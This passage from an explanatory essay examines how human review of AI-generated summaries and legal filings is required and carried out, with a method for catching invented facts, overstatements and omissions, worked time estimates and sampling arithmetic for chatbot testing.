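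Lawyers in the United States have a more direct duty to check AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says that they should never rely on or submit it without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", as LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task, and the opinion suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less.

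That allowance looks generous. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These products have probably improved since, but Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists LexisNexis as the tool behind a filing with seven fabricated precedents, for which a court penalised the lawyer in April 2026. UNC Law Library reports that one US state has made its court rules more specific, requiring verification that legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". That is an actual check, although it covers only the citations.

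Clinicians usually have to review and sign an AI-drafted note before it enters a patient's record. The signature makes a qualified person responsible for the note, but without a recording or transcript, the clinician can check the note only against their memory of the visit.

AI companies also set conditions for their customers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* requires human oversight and disclosure of AI use for high-risk uses such as legal, financial and employment matters, but only when consumers see the output, not when one business supplies another. An older version of the policy was more precise about the person's role. It required a qualified professional to review the content before it reached consumers, but did not specify how they should review it.

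| Rule | A person present | Competence | Authority to reject | An actual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, most high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Article 14, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Opinion 512 | Yes | Yes | Part of a lawyer's role | Yes, but the amount varies |
| Clinician's signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the clinician can compare it with |
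| Anthropic's older policy, high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, but no method given |

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer revised a brief with AI. He did not verify the citations, even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. After the other side objected to invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him, but not the firm, to pay $2,500.

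### What an effective check contains

The three kinds of error need different checks, and the order matters, because a summary can influence how a reviewer sees the source. A reviewer should:

1. Read the source before opening the summary, and list its conditions, exceptions and doubts.
2. Find every name, number, date and quotation from the summary in the source. This catches invented facts.
3. Put each main claim beside the passage it comes from and compare who it covers and how certain it is. This catches overstatements.
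4. Look for each item on the list in the summary, and restore any whose absence could change what the reader does. This catches missing qualifications.

Software can help with the second step. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool that checks legal citations against a collection of more than 18 million. As Hicks explains, the tool can show that a case exists but not that it supports the lawyer's point, so someone still has to read the case. In the Delaware case, a lookup would have found real cases but missed the false descriptions of them.

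Suppose an employer has a 12-page policy on working from abroad, and an assistant summarizes it in one page for staff. Here are three rules from the policy, each with the summary's version.

| Policy | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Employees may work abroad for up to 20 working days a year. | Employees may work abroad for up to 30 working days a year. | Invented fact |
| Managers should normally approve requests made 30 days ahead. | Managers must approve requests made 30 days ahead. | Overstatement |
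| Employees on a work visa need written approval from the legal team first (page 9). | – | Missing qualification |

A reviewer who searched the policy for "30" would find it in the rule about notice, so the reviewer has to check that the number belongs to the same claim. The change from "should normally" to "must" is easy to miss unless the reviewer compares the two sentences side by side. Nothing in the summary would lead anyone to the visa rule, although an employee who doesn't know about it could have trouble re-entering the country.

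A full check would take roughly 20 minutes, assuming the policy has 4,800 words and the reviewer reads 240 a minute.

| Step | Work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy and list its conditions | 20 minutes' reading and 5 for notes | 25 |
| Trace names, numbers, dates and quotations | 12 details at 30 seconds each | 6 |
| Compare scope and certainty | 10 claims at 30 seconds each | 5 |
| Look for the listed conditions | 8 conditions at 30 seconds each | 4 |
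| Total | | 40 |

If writing the page from scratch takes an hour, the assistant still saves 20 minutes, less the time for corrections. A reviewer who skipped the first and last steps would finish in 11 minutes and could correct the first two errors, but the visa rule would still be missing. The reviewer therefore spends most of the time finding missing qualifications, which automatic checks are also worst at catching. An organisation that often summarises the same document can write the list of conditions once, and each later check would then take about 15 minutes.

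### How much should people review?

One view is that a person should check every output that could have serious consequences. Opinion 512 takes this position for lawyers, though it lets the depth of the check vary. The main argument is that nobody knows in advance which outputs contain errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries with 50 serious errors, reviewers who checked everything and caught 60% of the errors missed 20. If they checked only a random tenth of the summaries, they would catch about three errors and miss about 47. Sampling can measure how often an assistant makes mistakes, but it doesn't protect people whose documents aren't picked, and someone like Aarons's client, whose only appeal brief was wrong, could be one of them.

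The opposing view is that the amount of review should depend on the risk, with sampling and automatic screening for lower-risk outputs. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks". Checking all 1,000 summaries at 40 minutes each would take 667 hours, or about four months of one person's full-time work. The studies of doctors' messages suggested that reviewing a draft can even take longer than writing the text from scratch.

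A requirement to review everything can also become a formality. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. Another article, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more. There is still little evidence that reviewers relax in this way, but lack of time is enough to make a review superficial.

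Suppose the organisation has only 100 hours to review its 1,000 summaries. It could check 150 of them properly, or spend six minutes on each, which isn't long enough to read the policy. The table assumes that a careful reviewer catches 60% of errors and a hurried one 20%.

| Use of the 100 hours | Summaries checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes each | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
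| Full checks, chosen at random | 150 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Full checks, chosen by risk | 150 | 25 | 15 |

With these assumptions, selective review catches more errors only if the chosen 150 summaries contain at least 17 of the 50 errors. Automatic screening might help find them, but it raises many false alarms when errors are rare and tends to miss omissions. An organisation could instead choose the summaries in which an error would do the most harm. This might catch fewer errors but prevent more harm.

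The harm a mistake could cause is also hard to judge. A summary of a policy on working abroad is routine for most employees, but an employee on a visa could lose a great deal if it is wrong. The type of document is therefore a poor guide to risk. It is better to ask who will act on the summary, whether they are likely to notice a mistake, and whether anyone could undo the result.

Full checks are easiest to justify where an error is hard to reverse and the person it affects can't detect it, as with a list of medicines or a court filing. Sampling makes more sense for internal notes whose readers know the subject. A rule that "a human must review the output" is too vague. It should specify which source the reviewer compares the output with, how much time the reviewer has, and whether the reviewer can reject the draft. An organisation can plant a few known errors, as researchers do, to find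 out how many its reviewers catch.

### When nobody stands in between

Nobody reads a website chatbot's reply or a Google AI Overview before the user does. Rules for these products often rely on disclosure. In the older version of its policy, Anthropic required businesses with customer-facing chatbots to tell users they were dealing with an AI. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the AI Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026. They took effect well before the rules on human oversight.

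Disclosure doesn't show customers which answer is wrong. In the road-sign experiment, telling people that an AI had written a summary did not protect their memories. Disclosure also leaves the checking to customers, and in *Moffatt* the tribunal saw no reason why they should have to verify one part of a company's website against another.

Before launch, the company's staff can still write questions whose answers depend on an exception, such as "I have already travelled. Can I still apply?", and compare the replies with the policy. They should ask each question several times, because answers vary, and repeat the test whenever the policy or the model changes. After launch, they can review a random sample of real conversations.

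A clean sample gives only limited reassurance. If a share p of all answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers is about 5%. A company that finds none can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, provided that its reviewers would have noticed every error. That could still mean nearly 10,000 wrong answers in a million conversations.

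For questions about refunds or eligibility, the company could have the chatbot quote the full rule or pass the customer to an employee. It could also honour whatever the chatbot promised. Few customers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so claims like Moffatt's may cost a company less than proper testing. Paying every customer who relied on a wrong answer would give the company a stronger reason to find errors before customers do.
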